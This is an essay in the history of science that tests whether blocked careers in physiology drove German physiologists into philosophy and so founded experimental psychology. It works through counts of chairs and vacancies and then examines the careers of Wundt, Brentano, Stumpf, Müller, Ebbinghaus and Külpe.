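The competition condition starts from the claim that careers in physiology had become blocked. Zloczower developed this claim in *Career opportunities and the growth of scientific discovery in 19th century Germany* (1966), a master's thesis at the Hebrew University, where Ben-David taught. While German ministries were founding chairs of physiology, a young man who did good work could hope for one soon, so able students entered the field and discoveries multiplied. But once nearly every university had its single chair, a newcomer could get one only when a professor died, retired or left. Zloczower argued that ambitious students then turned to newer specialties and that discovery in physiology slowed.

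In 1984 the historian R. Steven Turner, with Kerwin and Woolwine, re-examined the supposed link between jobs and discoveries in *Careers and Creativity in Nineteenth-Century Physiology*. The argument about the origin of psychology requires only the competition condition, which is a weaker claim than that link and concerns only posts. Physiologists might have kept making discoveries at the old rate while their lecturers waited longer for chairs, or discoveries might have declined because researchers had solved the easier problems, even if posts were still plentiful. Testing the condition therefore requires a count of openings and candidates.

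### Openings and candidates

Suppose that twenty universities have one chair of physiology each and that a professor holds his chair for twenty-five years. Then the average number of openings is

20 chairs ÷ 25 years = 0.8 a year,

or four every five years. At that rate it would take fifteen years to place the twelve men who ranked below full professor in 1864, even if nobody else joined the queue. A lecturer who had qualified at twenty-eight and came last would be forty-three.

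A fifteen-year wait is discouraging and fits Zloczower's picture of a field that had filled up. But the competition condition compares physiology with philosophy, and the same calculation gives a longer wait in philosophy. Philosophy's 36 chairs would produce 1.44 openings a year for 44 men below the rank of full professor, so it would take thirty-one years for all of them to get chairs.

The calculation assumes that vacancies come at an even rate, which is doubtful when so many of physiology's chairs were new. On the other hand, there were nineteen universities and only fifteen full professors of physiology in 1864, so universities had not quite finished founding chairs. The new German university at Strasbourg, which opened in 1872, also needed a physiologist. The table gives the odds for the ten years after 1864 under different assumptions, counting only the men already waiting in 1864.

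| Assumption for 1865–1874 | Openings | Men waiting | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy: 36 chairs, each held for 25 years | 14 | 44 | about 1 in 3 |
| Physiology: 15 chairs, each held for 25 years, with vacancies evenly spread | 6 | 12 | 1 in 2 |
| Physiology: nobody leaves except Helmholtz, and no new chairs | 1 | 12 | 1 in 12 |
| Physiology: nobody leaves except Helmholtz, but five new chairs | 6 | 12 | 1 in 2 |

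Philosophy offered better odds only if physiology had fewer than four openings in the decade. Helmholtz's move to a chair of physics in 1871 created one, and Strasbourg provided another. If professors in their forties died at a little over 1 percent a year, which is a guess, about two out of fifteen would die in ten years. That makes four openings, not counting any new chairs at the other universities that had no full professor of physiology. On these assumptions, the odds in the two fields were about equal, and physiology's were better if ministries founded even two of the missing chairs in time.

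Ben-David and Collins could answer that the twelve men were not the only rivals. In a sociology dissertation, *The Politics of Innovation*, Habinek (2016) traced where the directors of German university institutes in the life sciences had worked before their appointments. In 1850 only three of the twelve directors of physiology institutes had come straight from another post in physiology. The others often came from a neighbouring subject such as anatomy. If even six anatomists also competed for the four openings, the odds in physiology would fall to about one in five, and philosophy would become the better choice.

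Physiology's high reputation may have had a similar effect. A fashionable science attracts recruits, and a count taken in 1864 leaves out everyone who qualified in the next few years. Philosophy had fewer new admirers. But the number of extra rivals in physiology is unknown, and adding or removing a handful of men changes the result, so this argument can't settle the comparison.

### Had physiology filled up by the 1860s?

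Zloczower's account depends on when the supply of new posts ran out. Habinek counts institutes rather than chairs at eighteen universities, leaving out Kiel and Strasbourg because they came under Prussian or German rule too late. To be counted, an institute had to have a name that tied it to a subject, premises for its equipment and a professor in charge. None of the universities had a physiology institute in 1810, twelve had one in 1850, and all eighteen had one by 1890.

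| University | Physiology institute from |
|---|---|
| Freiburg | 1821 |
| Breslau | 1839 |
| Giessen | 1843 |
| Berlin | 1855 |
| Bonn | 1859 |
| Erlangen | 1862 |

These dates broadly support the claim that the field was close to full by the mid-1860s, but they complicate the story of a sudden boom in new chairs after 1850. Two-thirds of the universities already had an institute with a professor in charge before the boom began. When a ministry created a separate chair of physiology, it may have given it to the man who had been running the institute for years. A professor who had directed an institute since the early 1840s would probably be near the end of his career by 1870, so his chair would come free much sooner than that of a man first appointed in 1860.

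It is also hard to treat the chairs as one national queue. Sociologists often model careers as chains of vacancies, in which each departure lets someone move up and opens a place behind him. Habinek judged this model unsuitable for the German institutes. Some directors switched subjects, others held several institutes at once, and others never moved. A man might also take a post in one town merely to wait for an opening in another. A professor who took on a second institute filled an opening that would be counted as free in the arithmetic.

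Candidates also did not have an equal chance at every vacancy. In 1850 five of the six directors of life-science institutes at Tübingen had taken their doctorates there, as had all three at Jena, while Berlin and Bonn had none of their own graduates in charge. *State-building and the Origins of Disciplinary Specialization in Nineteenth Century Germany*, which uses the appointments of full professors in the life sciences from 1770 to 1880, found that universities outside Prussia, Baden and Bavaria kept promoting their own students until relatively late in the century. In 1850 seven of Habinek's eighteen universities lay outside those three states. If an outsider had no chance at those seven, the openings available to him would fall from 0.8 a year to about 0.5, or one every two years.

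That would make physiology look blocked to a lecturer at Heidelberg or Berlin, but only if philosophers hired more openly. The study covers only the life sciences, and philosophy faculties may well have preferred their own students too. The barrier was also coming down. By 1890 only one of Jena's six directors, and none of Tübingen's seven, had trained at the university where he worked.

### Other ways out

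A physiologist who gave up hope of a chair in his own subject could move to a neighbouring medical subject instead of philosophy. Most physiologists had medical degrees, and the medical faculties were creating posts in these subjects while physiology chairs were filling up. Pathology, the study of diseased tissue, had institutes at only three of Habinek's eighteen universities in 1850 and at all of them by 1890. At least fifteen new institutes were therefore created, about as many as the chairs that had made physiology attractive in the 1850s.

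Newer specialties also branched off from physiology. The first institute of histology, the microscopic study of tissues, dates from 1865. Berlin alone added institutes of experimental physiology in 1877, physiological physics in 1880 and physiological chemistry in 1882. Former physiologists were in demand for posts in these fields. In 1890, more directors in other life sciences came from anatomy and physiology than from any other subject.

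This part of the evidence favours Zloczower over Ben-David and Collins. Zloczower expected a full field to send its young men into newer specialties, and the German life sciences produced a great many of these. In most of them a man stayed within the natural sciences and risked neither his standing nor his methods. If blocked careers were the cause, most of the men who left physiology should have gone into pathology and physiological chemistry, and very few into philosophy. Blocked careers therefore cannot explain why anyone chose philosophy. A man who did so needed either an interest in its questions or some reason to think that a philosophy faculty would prefer him to its own candidates.

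Ben-David and Collins could partly reply that several of the Berlin institutes opened too late for a man choosing a career around 1870, and that a physiologist who had spent his career measuring nerves and muscles might have been poorly prepared to examine diseased organs. In Habinek's map of appointments for 1890, pathology forms its own cluster, apart from most of the older group of anatomy, zoology and physiology, so perhaps few men moved between them. A physiologist who studied vision or hearing was already closer to a philosopher's questions about perception than to a pathologist's work. But this reply brings in the content of the physiologist's research, which the competition condition was supposed to leave out.

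### Was philosophy easier?

Ross challenged the other half of the condition in "On the Origins of Psychology", a 1967 comment in the *American Sociological Review*. Ben-David and Collins replied in the same issue, and *Academic Politics in the History of Science* returned to her objection in 1980.

Philosophy grew slowly. It had 36 full professors in 1864, and a 1913 count cited by Kusch gives 39 in 1892, 42 in 1900 and 44 in 1913. If the two sources defined philosophy the same way, which they may not have, the subject gained only three chairs in twenty-eight years, and the founding of Strasbourg probably accounts for at least one. Physiology went from fifteen full professors to about twenty in roughly the same time, if each university had one by the end. By Zloczower's own test, philosophy had filled up long before physiology did.

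Ben-David and Collins do not have to deny this, since a crowded field can still be less crowded than another one. Philosophy also had the advantage of size, which ratios of candidates to chairs don't show. With almost two chairs at each university and professors of every age, it had one or two openings every year, whereas physiology might go several years without one. A man who needed a salary soon could reasonably prefer poor odds every year to better odds every few years. This argument is weaker for a lecturer with a private income, who could afford to wait.

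Even so, the figures describe the average candidate in philosophy, and a physiologist was a very different candidate. He had trained in medicine, had usually published nothing on Plato or Kant, and needed the votes of a faculty in which most professors taught languages, history or the sciences. His chances may have been among the worst. For the competition condition to hold for him, something had to offset these disadvantages.

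### The advantage of a specialty

Ross's explanation is that an experimental specialty gave a man an edge over other philosophers. Most candidates for a chair of philosophy could lecture on logic and the history of philosophy, and the faculty had little basis for choosing among them except the candidates' reputations and their teachers' opinions. A candidate who could also demonstrate experiments on sensation offered a course that the others could not. At most universities, professors of physics or chemistry sat in the same faculty and could understand his work better than a treatise on metaphysics.

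Philosophy could be overcrowded and still offer an experimenter better prospects than an ordinary philosopher. Suppose that 44 men compete for 14 chairs, that four of them have an experimental specialty, and that faculties want such a man for two of the chairs. Each of the four then has a one in two chance of getting a chair, while each of the other 40, competing for the remaining 12, has a three in ten chance.

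Ross's explanation covers the four founders who had begun as philosophers, whom the competition condition leaves out. It also gives physiology's reputation a different role. On her view, a migrant keeps his laboratory methods because they help him get a chair. Those methods would have been a handicap if the professors and ministry officials who chose among the candidates had despised experiments. Both accounts therefore require science to have high standing, but Ross's depends on its standing with these employers rather than with the migrant's old colleagues.

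The specialty explanation is weak on timing. A specialty helps a candidate only if appointing faculties already recognize it, and in the 1860s there were no psychological laboratories, so no one had won a chair for running one. A lecturer who took up reaction times then could not know whether faculties would ever want such work. By the 1890s, a lecturer could see that men with this training were winning chairs. The explanation is therefore more convincing for the followers than for the founders, and the competition condition, if it is right at all, is needed mainly to explain the first man to cross over.

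The chair counts after 1892 are consistent with experimental psychologists having an advantage in competition. They gained seven chairs between 1892 and 1913, while the total rose by only five, so they must have taken some posts that would otherwise have gone to other philosophers. But most of the successful men belonged to Wundt's line of students, and a famous teacher who wrote letters on their behalf could have produced the same result. To separate the two explanations, a historian would have to compare Wundt's experimental students with those who wrote philosophical theses under him and see which group won chairs sooner.

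Laboratories also offered a more modest benefit. They needed assistants, and an assistant's pay helped a young man through the years before a professorship. *Academic Politics in the History of Science* notes that two historians of German university staff thought private income and family support more important in general, but that the younger psychologists seem to have needed the money. Friedrich Schumann was an assistant for nearly twenty years, first to Müller in Göttingen and then to Stumpf in Berlin, and for much of that time he required a stipend on top of his salary. His case suggests that the specialty could keep someone in academic life but was not a quick way to a chair.

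Psychologists were not alone in specialising. *Academic Politics* cites the philosopher Julius Baumann's 1890s survey of German philosophy as contemporary evidence of specialisation in the subject. If other philosophers were also developing specialties, then taking up experiments was one version of a common response to crowding, and the state of physiology would explain less about the founding of psychology laboratories than Ben-David and Collins claimed.

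### Odds and motives

Physiology had few openings and a long wait for a chair, so its lecturers as a group may have been leaving for lack of chairs. Five openings a year for twelve candidates would have ruled that out. But the actual figures give no good reason to think the wait was shorter in philosophy, and on the simplest reading it was longer.

Even a clear difference in the counts would not explain most individual decisions. All twelve of the men below full professor in 1864 faced much the same shortage of chairs, but only Wundt is known as a founder of psychology. Something else must have distinguished him, perhaps a worse relationship with the professors who wrote references, less money to live on while he waited, or a stronger interest in the mind. A table of ranks also doesn't show whether a man left physiology in despair or with relief.

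A lecturer also acted on the odds as he saw them. He had no national table of candidates and vacancies, but he knew which professors were old or ill, which ministry was building an institute, and whether his own teacher would recommend him. His professor's support could affect his prospects more than how crowded the field was. When Helmholtz left Heidelberg in 1871, the chair went to someone other than Wundt, who probably learned more about his future in physiology from that decision than he would have from national figures.

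Historians need the records of particular careers to understand such decisions better. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science describes a project that followed a wide range of life scientists as they tried to secure careers, using the files of faculties and ministries in Prussia and Bavaria and the records of the annual meetings of German scientists and doctors. Historians can use such files to learn which posts a man was considered for, who opposed him, how long he kept trying, and in what order these events happened. If a physiologist had already drawn up a programme for an experimental psychology before he lost the chair he wanted, the loss might explain why he left physiology but not why he became interested in psychology.

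## How far the founders' careers fit the account

Wilhelm Wundt drew up a programme for a scientific psychology nine years before Heidelberg passed him over for the chair of physiology. He was the only founder who moved from physiology to philosophy, so Ben-David and Collins's explanation depends more on his career than on anyone else's. The difficulty of getting a chair probably explains when he changed fields, but by then he had long been interested in psychology and its place within philosophy.

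### Wundt's years at Heidelberg

Wundt, the son of a village pastor near Mannheim, began to study medicine at Tübingen in 1851. According to *Wundt's first forty three years*, he chose medicine because it let him leave his mother's house for a town where his uncle, Friedrich Arnold, was professor of anatomy and physiology. Within a year he wanted to be a scientist like his uncle, and in 1852 he followed Arnold to Heidelberg.

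Wundt's early research was ordinary physiology. In 1854 he shared a university prize for a study of how cutting certain nerves changes the breathing of rabbits. He did the operations at home, with his mother assisting. In 1855 he came first in all three fields of the state medical examination, then worked for six months in the women's ward of the university hospital. After a semester in Berlin with the physiologists Johannes Müller and Emil du Bois-Reymond, he took his Habilitation in physiology in 1856 and became a Privatdozent at Heidelberg. It was a good time to enter the field, during the boom in physiology chairs.

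Helmholtz took over the Heidelberg chair in 1858, and Wundt became his assistant. Over the next five years Wundt's interests shifted towards the mind. He published on the theory of sense perception, gave his first lectures on psychology in 1862 and brought out *Lectures on the Human and Animal Mind* in 1863. Araujo (2016), in the *Introduction* to a book on Wundt's philosophy, dates Wundt's first programme for a scientific psychology to 1862.

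One of Wundt's early questions came from astronomy. Astronomers timed stars as they crossed the grid lines in a telescope, and different observers recorded slightly different times for the same event. The result depended on whether the observer first attended to the star or to the timing device. A chapter excerpted in Perlego's *Wilhelm Wundt*, a collection of passages from histories of psychology, describes how Wundt took up this problem as a young assistant and traces his whole career as a psychologist to a single moment of insight about it. Such stories call for caution. Legends about these years are so common that *Wilhelm Wundt in Großbothen and in Heidelberg: Myth and Reality* (Gundlach, Stock and Schneider, 2025) goes back to the primary sources.

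Wundt's 1863 book is firmer evidence. In a passage that Kusch translates, Wundt called psychology a philosophical science and claimed that most of the few independent philosophical studies of the day belonged to it. He was then a lecturer in physiology with no immediate prospect of a post in philosophy.

Historians disagree about when Wundt stopped working for Helmholtz. The Darwin Correspondence Project's *Wilhelm Maximilian (Wilhelm) Wundt*, a short biographical note, gives 1863, Kusch gives 1864 and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 1865. The 1864 date fits most neatly, because Wundt became an Extraordinarius that year, but the argument holds for all three. In each case he stopped at least five years before Helmholtz left Heidelberg, and he spent the years in between teaching anthropology and medical psychology.

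When Helmholtz moved to Berlin in 1871, Heidelberg gave the chair of physiology to someone other than Wundt. The Darwin Correspondence Project lists Wundt as "professor" from 1871 to 1873, as distinct from Extraordinarius, but the entry probably records a change of title or terms, since neither Kusch nor the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a chair before Zurich. If he had held a chair in those years, it would be odd to call his career blocked.

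Wundt spent part of the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 as an army doctor and then turned his lectures into a textbook, *Principles of Physiological Psychology*. It was published over 1873 and 1874, so sources date it to either year. The title is weaker evidence that this was a physiologist's book than it seems. Lotze had used the phrase "physiological psychology" in 1852, and in those decades "physiological" often meant little more than "experimental". Some German writers also proposed a physiological aesthetics and pedagogy.

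Much of this sequence fits a blocked career. Wundt won his first chair at forty-two, eighteen years after his Habilitation, in a different subject and country. He left Heidelberg within three years of the decision against him. His psychological writing of the early 1860s fits less well, because he did it when his prospects in physiology still looked fair.

Wundt's turn to psychology may also have helped cause the obstacle in his career, rather than resulting from it. The electors at Heidelberg wanted a physiologist, and Wundt had spent about seven years lecturing on subjects at the edge of physiology. They may have passed him over for the chair because of his interest in the mind.

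Ben-David and Collins could still say that Wundt's failure to get a chair of physiology in 1871 turned a side interest into a career, and that he would otherwise have gone on writing about the mind as a physiologist, as Helmholtz did. But the failure would then explain less than it does in their 1966 article. Wundt's earlier interests are the obvious reason why he, rather than another man waiting for a chair of physiology, went into philosophy.

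### Zurich, Leipzig and the laboratory

In 1874 Zurich appointed Wundt to a chair of "inductive philosophy", a title that seems made for someone with scientific training. He moved to Leipzig a year later. Fahrenberg (2016), in *Zum Kontext des Fragments aus Wundts Rede 1874*, points out that Wundt's inaugural lectures at both universities dealt with the connection between philosophy and the separate sciences. The Zurich lecture was about the task of philosophy in the present, and the Leipzig lecture was titled "On the Influence of Philosophy on the Individual Sciences". A physiologist who had come to reform philosophy might have been expected to speak about the influence of the sciences on philosophy instead.

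*Windelband als Heidelberger Ordinarius der Philosophie*, a study of the Heidelberg philosophers, reports that in 1875 Leipzig offered a chair to Kuno Fischer, a celebrated historian of philosophy, before it turned to Wundt. Fischer declined because he was serving as Heidelberg's prorector, in effect its head, and thought it bad form to leave while in office. Leipzig then decided to hire two less famous men with more modest salary expectations, Max Heinze and Wundt.

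Fischer's refusal shows how much a single career could depend on accident. One vacancy had become two posts, which nobody could have predicted from the number and ages of professors. Leipzig's first choice worked on the history of philosophy, which suggests that the university was not especially eager for a laboratory scientist. It may have become more willing to hire one once it had two posts to fill. *Portraits of Pioneers in Psychology*, also excerpted by Perlego, describes Wundt's role there as helping to build a philosophy based on science, at a time when many people thought that philosophy had stopped making progress.

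Scholars disagree about whether the laboratory was founded in 1879. In 1984 W. M. O'Neil argued that it emerged gradually between 1877 and 1882, and that later American psychologists invented the fixed date. Araujo objects that Wundt himself named 1879 as the year when psychological experiments began at Leipzig.

University recognition is harder to date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also puts it in 1879. *Academic Politics in the History of Science* cites a letter in which Wundt apparently said recognition came only after Breslau had offered him a chair, and another text in which he implied his new journal had prompted it. If the journal did prompt it, recognition came no earlier than 1881. So 1879 is a good date for the first experiments, while O'Neil's longer period better describes how a room with some equipment became a university institute.

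The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates Wundt's journal, *Philosophische Studien*, to 1881 and Kusch dates it to 1883, probably because the first issue appeared in 1881 and the first complete volume in 1883. The journal mainly published experiments, but Wundt deliberately chose a title that means "Philosophical Studies". He later described it as a battle cry, meant to claim the new psychology for philosophy.

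Kurt Danziger gives the best reason for starting the discipline's history at Leipzig, whatever the exact year. In *Las Raices Historicas del Laboratorio psicológico* (Danziger, 1990), a Spanish translation of a chapter on the origins of the psychological laboratory, he argues that researchers at Leipzig were the first to practise scientific psychology as the organised and self-conscious work of a community, and that this community produced others like it. Ben-David and Collins would accept this, but Danziger disagreed with them about how the community formed.

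### Philosophy as a motive

Wundt wrote a lot of philosophy, which suggests that he did not enter the field only for the salary. He published a two-volume logic between 1880 and 1883, an ethics in 1886 and a *System of Philosophy* in 1889, in the same decade as his laboratory's first years. According to Kusch's summary of the logic, Wundt held that psychologists study how people actually think and logicians study how people must think to gain knowledge, but that logicians have to begin with the psychological study of thought. He wanted his metaphysics to rest on the results of the sciences, yet he concluded that the world is a totality of wills and that its development is the development of the will of God. He supervised 186 doctoral dissertations at Leipzig, and about a third of them apparently dealt with purely philosophical topics.

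Wundt may have written his philosophical works from conviction, or he may have needed to persuade philosophers that a man with no formal training in their subject deserved his chair. Kusch leaves room for the second explanation when he remarks that two of the other founders, G. E. Müller and Hermann Ebbinghaus, saw no need to justify their positions by writing on traditional philosophical topics. But Wundt had no philosophy chair to protect in 1863, when he first claimed psychology for philosophy. The need to win acceptance could explain how much philosophy he published after 1875, but not where his interest in it came from.

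Danziger criticised the 1966 argument in "The Social Origins of Modern Psychology" (1979), a chapter that also discusses other factors in Wundt's decision to change fields. *Academic Politics in the History of Science* calls the critique "telling". Danziger's 1980 article, *El experimento psicológico de Wundt a la luz de su filosofía de la ciencia*, gives a reason to look beyond the market for academic posts. It argues that Wundt worked out his research programme and his philosophy of science together. Although he had been a professor of inductive philosophy, Wundt opposed inductivism, the view that scientists reach explanations by collecting observations and generalising from them. He gave priority to the search for explanations, and thought that in psychology these depend on a kind of causality peculiar to the mind. He thought people could observe this causality in acts of will and in apperception,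 the act of bringing something to the centre of attention.

Wundt's treatment of Weber's law shows how this philosophy affected his science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he rejected the view that the law describes the excitation of nerves, because a person judging the strength of a sensation must already be attending to it and comparing it with another. Nobody can find out what the excitation would feel like without that attention, so the law may just as well describe how people compare sensations. Wundt used the same measurements as the physiologists and drew a conclusion that kept psychology from becoming a branch of physiology.

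Wundt's views on explanation and method are awkward for the status condition. If he mainly wanted the respect of his former colleagues in physiology, he had little reason to reject their standards of explanation by insisting that no study of bodily processes could explain how mental events are connected. He kept the physiologists' instruments and trusted experiments on sensation and perception, but he eventually thought experiments of little use for studying thought, emotion and the will. He wanted scholars to study the higher processes by comparing languages, myths and customs.

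Araujo goes further than Danziger in treating philosophy as a source of the new psychology. He argues that Wundt wanted a new psychology because he was dissatisfied with the earlier German psychological tradition. Araujo also criticises later historians for neglecting Wundt's philosophy. He quotes Charles Judd, one of Wundt's American students, who wrote in 1897 that "some knowledge of Wundt's philosophical position is essential" for understanding his psychology.

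Scholars disagree about whether Wundt had a single project, which complicates this reading. Some historians find the same principles throughout his work. Carl Graumann distinguished a Heidelberg programme, from 1857 to 1874, from a Leipzig programme that began in 1875. If Graumann is right, the break came almost exactly when Wundt changed posts, and his new position may have changed his ideas. Robert Richards, however, located the turning point in the first edition of the textbook, which Wundt wrote while still at Heidelberg. Richards's dating favours Araujo, because it means Wundt's ideas changed before he took the new chair.

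Wundt's dissatisfaction with older psychology explains what he wanted to do, and is compatible with the view that a shortage of chairs in physiology helped to determine where he ended up doing it. The 1966 account's weakness is that it treats his earlier ideas as ones any ambitious physiologist might have picked up.

### Adolf Horwicz's objection

Wundt's appointment at Leipzig provoked a public dispute. Millán (2023), in *My Opponent Prof. W*, identifies the appointment's main critic as Adolf Horwicz, a writer on psychology a year older than Wundt. Horwicz did not object to using physiology to understand the mind. In 1872 he had published *Psychological Analyses on a Physiological Basis*, and readers came to regard it and Wundt's textbook as the two representative works of the new physiological psychology.

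Horwicz and Wundt argued in print in 1879 and 1880, in a journal devoted to scientific philosophy. Horwicz had written on how feelings relate to ideas, and Wundt replied in *Psychologische Tatsachen und Hypothesen* (1879) that the dispute concerned facts and hypotheses. He complained that Horwicz had deduced many of his results from preconceived ideas and had no clear method. Horwicz thought Wundt was trying to destroy his scientific reputation.

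Millán finds that Horwicz and Wundt disagreed in their exchange about whether psychologists should look for a single bodily process to which all mental processes reduce, whether they should reason inductively, and how the new psychology should relate to philosophy. These disagreements do not closely match the two men's careers. The title of Horwicz's book suggests some sympathy for explaining the mind through the body, while Wundt, who had trained as a physiologist, came to firmly oppose reducing one to the other.

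According to Millán, the debate grew out of a longer struggle between professional philosophers and the physiologists who began to take chairs of philosophy in the early 1870s. This supports Ben-David and Collins on an important point, because it means people at the time saw movement between the two fields. But apart from Wundt, the known founders all trained as philosophers. If other physiologists crossed over, they did not found schools that historians of psychology remember.

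Some of the hostility may have been rivalry. Horwicz had published his own physiological psychology first, and then saw Wundt, a competitor, win a leading chair. He was also harsh toward people who had never been physiologists. In 1875, the year of Wundt's appointment, Brentano published *Herr Horwicz als Recensent* to defend himself against a harsh review by Horwicz. Horwicz's objection is good evidence that the Leipzig appointment was controversial, but weaker evidence that philosophers as a group were already uniting against physiologists.

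### Five philosophers who turned to experiment

Kusch counts six key figures in the new psychology, which took some of its methods from the natural sciences. Five are the founders on Ben-David and Collins's 1966 list. The sixth is Oswald Külpe, who counts as a follower under their test because he studied with Wundt. Of the six, only Wundt lacked a formal philosophical education.

| Name | Training | First chair of philosophy | Age reached that year | Source of experimental methods |
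|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm Wundt | Medicine, physiology | Zurich, 1874 | 42 | Physiology laboratories |
| Franz Brentano | Philosophy | Vienna, 1874 | 36 | Took natural science as a model; ran no experiments |
| Carl Stumpf | Philosophy, under Brentano and Lotze | Würzburg, 1873 | 25 | Musical expertise; did little laboratory work |
| G. E. Müller | Philosophy, under Lotze and Moritz Drobisch | Göttingen, 1881 | 31 | Fechner's psychophysics |
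| Hermann Ebbinghaus | Philosophy, at Bonn | Breslau, 1894 | 44 | Fechner's *Elements of Psychophysics* |
| Oswald Külpe | Philosophy and psychology, under Müller and Wundt | Würzburg, 1893 | 31 | Müller and Wundt |

Brentano wrote his 1862 dissertation on Aristotle's concept of being and became a priest two years later. When he qualified as a lecturer at Würzburg in 1866, he defended the thesis that the only true method of philosophy is that of natural science. He gave up his post and the priesthood in 1873 and became a professor in Vienna the next year, but from 1880 to 1894 he taught there only as a lecturer.

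Brentano's case for a psychological laboratory followed from his theory of the mind. He distinguished identifying the basic elements of consciousness from finding the laws by which mental states come and go. He thought that these laws depend mainly on processes in the nervous system, so finding them requires physiology. He also thought that identifying the elements requires instruments, because psychologists cannot analyse sensations properly without them. Kusch interprets Brentano as a philosopher who wanted to raise the low standing of his subject by tying it to the more prestigious natural sciences. On this reading, the difference in status influenced him, although he never moved from one field to the other.

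Stumpf's career is the furthest from a blocked one. He was a full professor at twenty-five, a year before Wundt had any chair, and later held chairs in Prague, Halle, Munich and Berlin. Kusch's count of psychologists in philosophy chairs begins with Stumpf in 1873. That year he published a book on the psychological origin of the idea of space. The first volume of his *Psychology of Tone* followed ten years later, so he did not get his first chair for the work on hearing that made his name as a psychologist.

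Stumpf was also a reluctant experimenter. None of his most influential writings came out of laboratory research. In a dispute with Wundt about how people hear musical sounds, he placed a trained musician's judgement above laboratory measurements. His career therefore leaves little for the status condition to explain.

Müller is the best example of an experimental specialist who profited from his specialty. He studied under Drobisch, a follower of Herbart, at Leipzig, and then under Lotze at Göttingen. His 1873 dissertation suggested a bodily explanation of attention, that it depends on changes in the blood supply to the cortex. His second major work, in 1878, was on psychophysics, and Kusch attributes his appointment as Lotze's successor three years later to its success. This fits Dorothy Ross's suggestion that a scientific specialty gave men an advantage over other philosophers.

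The encyclopedia article *Wundt, Wilhelm* describes Lotze as a mentor of Brentano, Stumpf and Müller. Lotze could not teach them laboratory technique, but he could show them that a professor of philosophy might write with authority about nerves and sensations. Philosophy students at Göttingen had met a partly scientific version of the philosopher's role well before Wundt moved to Zurich.

Ebbinghaus, who was born in the same year as Müller and also completed a philosophical dissertation in 1873, had no such teacher. Working alone and away from any centre of psychology, he took the idea of measurement from Fechner's book and applied it to memory, which, unlike the sensations Fechner measured, has no immediate stimulus. In *On Memory* (1885) he reported how much harder longer lists are to learn, how repeated learning strengthens recall, and how much people forget over time.

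Ebbinghaus became an Extraordinarius in Berlin in 1886, but the philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey and others opposed his promotion to a chair there, and he did not get one until 1894, at Breslau. He had waited fourteen years after qualifying as a lecturer, compared with about three for Müller. Both men wrote almost entirely on experimental psychology, so the specialty alone can't account for the difference. Müller succeeded his own teacher, whereas Ebbinghaus had no powerful professor behind him. Two careers prove little, but the comparison suggests that a patron could matter more than experimental methods for getting a chair.

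By the 1890s, Külpe could combine philosophy and psychology without having to invent the combination or defend a change of field, because his teachers Müller and Wundt had already made careers of it. He began his dissertation under Müller and finished it under Wundt in 1887. He became Wundt's assistant the following year and professor of philosophy at Würzburg in 1893. Like Wundt, he wrote on logic and the theory of knowledge as well as psychology.

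Külpe soon rejected much of Wundt's philosophy. Influenced by Ernst Mach and Richard Avenarius, who wanted to exclude an acting self from psychological explanation, he dropped the idea of a separate mental causality. He also disputed the limits Wundt had set on experiment. At Würzburg, he and his students gave experienced subjects problems to solve and asked them to report how they reached their answers, sometimes timing them. The reports led them to claim that some thoughts involve no images or sensations.

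Külpe's case strongly supports a central idea of the 1966 article. Wundt's philosophy may have been essential to his reasons for founding the laboratory, but Külpe could continue the experimental work without accepting that philosophy. Once there were teachers, assistantships and chairs for people who did experiments, experimental work no longer depended on the beliefs that had started it.

### Whether philosophers can be role hybrids

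*Academic Politics in the History of Science* doubts that the 1966 explanation applies beyond Wundt, and the other founders' careers support that doubt. Kusch still defends his own looser version of the concept. He accepts the corrections that Ross and others made about competition and specialisation, but argues that the first generation developed, or at least advocated, a role that blurred the line between philosophy and natural science. Part of his evidence is that people on both sides of the dispute described the first generation this way at the time.

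The defence succeeds as a description. It explains why Brentano, who ran no experiments, and Müller, who wrote only about experimental work, could seem to contemporaries to belong to the same movement. It also allows for large differences within the group. Wundt and Külpe wrote on logic as well as running experiments, while Müller and Ebbinghaus avoided traditional philosophical topics. Stumpf called for experiments but was long half-hearted about doing them.

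But Kusch's version gives up most of the original explanation, because the philosophers who took up experiment stayed in their own profession, so no move could have caused a role conflict. They borrowed from a neighbouring profession, and the conflict came later, when some of their fellow philosophers objected. In the 1966 sense, only Wundt was a role hybrid, and the others were philosophers who made experiment part of their profession's work.

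According to Ben-David and Collins, a gap in status between physiology and philosophy, without better career prospects in philosophy, should have left the study of perception to physiologists. Yet Brentano was calling for a scientific philosophy in 1866, Stumpf had a chair of philosophy in 1873, and Müller was explaining attention by the flow of blood in the same year. None of them was waiting for a chair of physiology, and all three had committed themselves before Wundt left Heidelberg. A mixed role could evidently begin to form inside philosophy without anyone moving there from physiology.

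Wundt may still have been indispensable for the laboratory. Müller held his chair for six years before Göttingen granted him facilities for experiments, and by then Wundt's laboratory at Leipzig was a working example to copy. Brentano asked the Austrian government for an institute in the mid-1870s, before any such example existed, and did not get one. A philosopher could argue for experiments on his own authority, but Wundt had spent years in laboratories and knew how to run one.

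## Laboratories inside philosophy chairs, 1879 to 1941

Other professors soon copied Wundt's laboratory, beginning with Müller at Göttingen, and by 1898 philosophy professors in Germany and Austria had set up eleven more. *Windelband in Straßburg*, a chapter in Horst Gundlach's book on the philosopher Wilhelm Windelband, lists these laboratories. The founding dates are approximate because historians disagree on whether a laboratory began with a few instruments, a room or a grant. Kusch reports that the number of German psychology serials also grew, from three in 1880 to fifty-nine in 1925.

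This looks like the "take-off" that Ben-David and Collins described, but it did not bring independence. The historian Mitchell Ash's *Academic Politics in the History of Science* found that the Leipzig laboratory did not make experimental psychology a separate subject in the German universities. His 2002 lecture, *Psychologie als Wissenschaft und Beruf seit 1850*, adds that the experimenters did not even make their way of working the dominant one in psychology. The laboratory heads were professors of philosophy, so when one died or moved, the vacancy was in philosophy.

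### How Wundt's institute worked

Wundt wrote a history of his institute, *Das Institut für experimentelle Psychologie*, for the university's five-hundredth anniversary in 1909. When he arrived in 1875, the ministry gave him a small former lecture room for his demonstration equipment. The students' first experiments there relied on Wundt's own instruments. The ministry approved a small grant, a post for an assistant and the rank of university institute only around 1883.

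On the first day of each semester, Wundt met with all the members of his institute and announced the research topics, considering older members' wishes where he could. Everyone joined one or more groups, each with its own topic. Experiments on the mind needed groups because a person observing his own sensations could rarely run the apparatus at the same time, and because one observer's results needed checking against another's. An experienced member led each group, analysed the results and prepared them for publication. The records belonged to the institute even if nobody published them.

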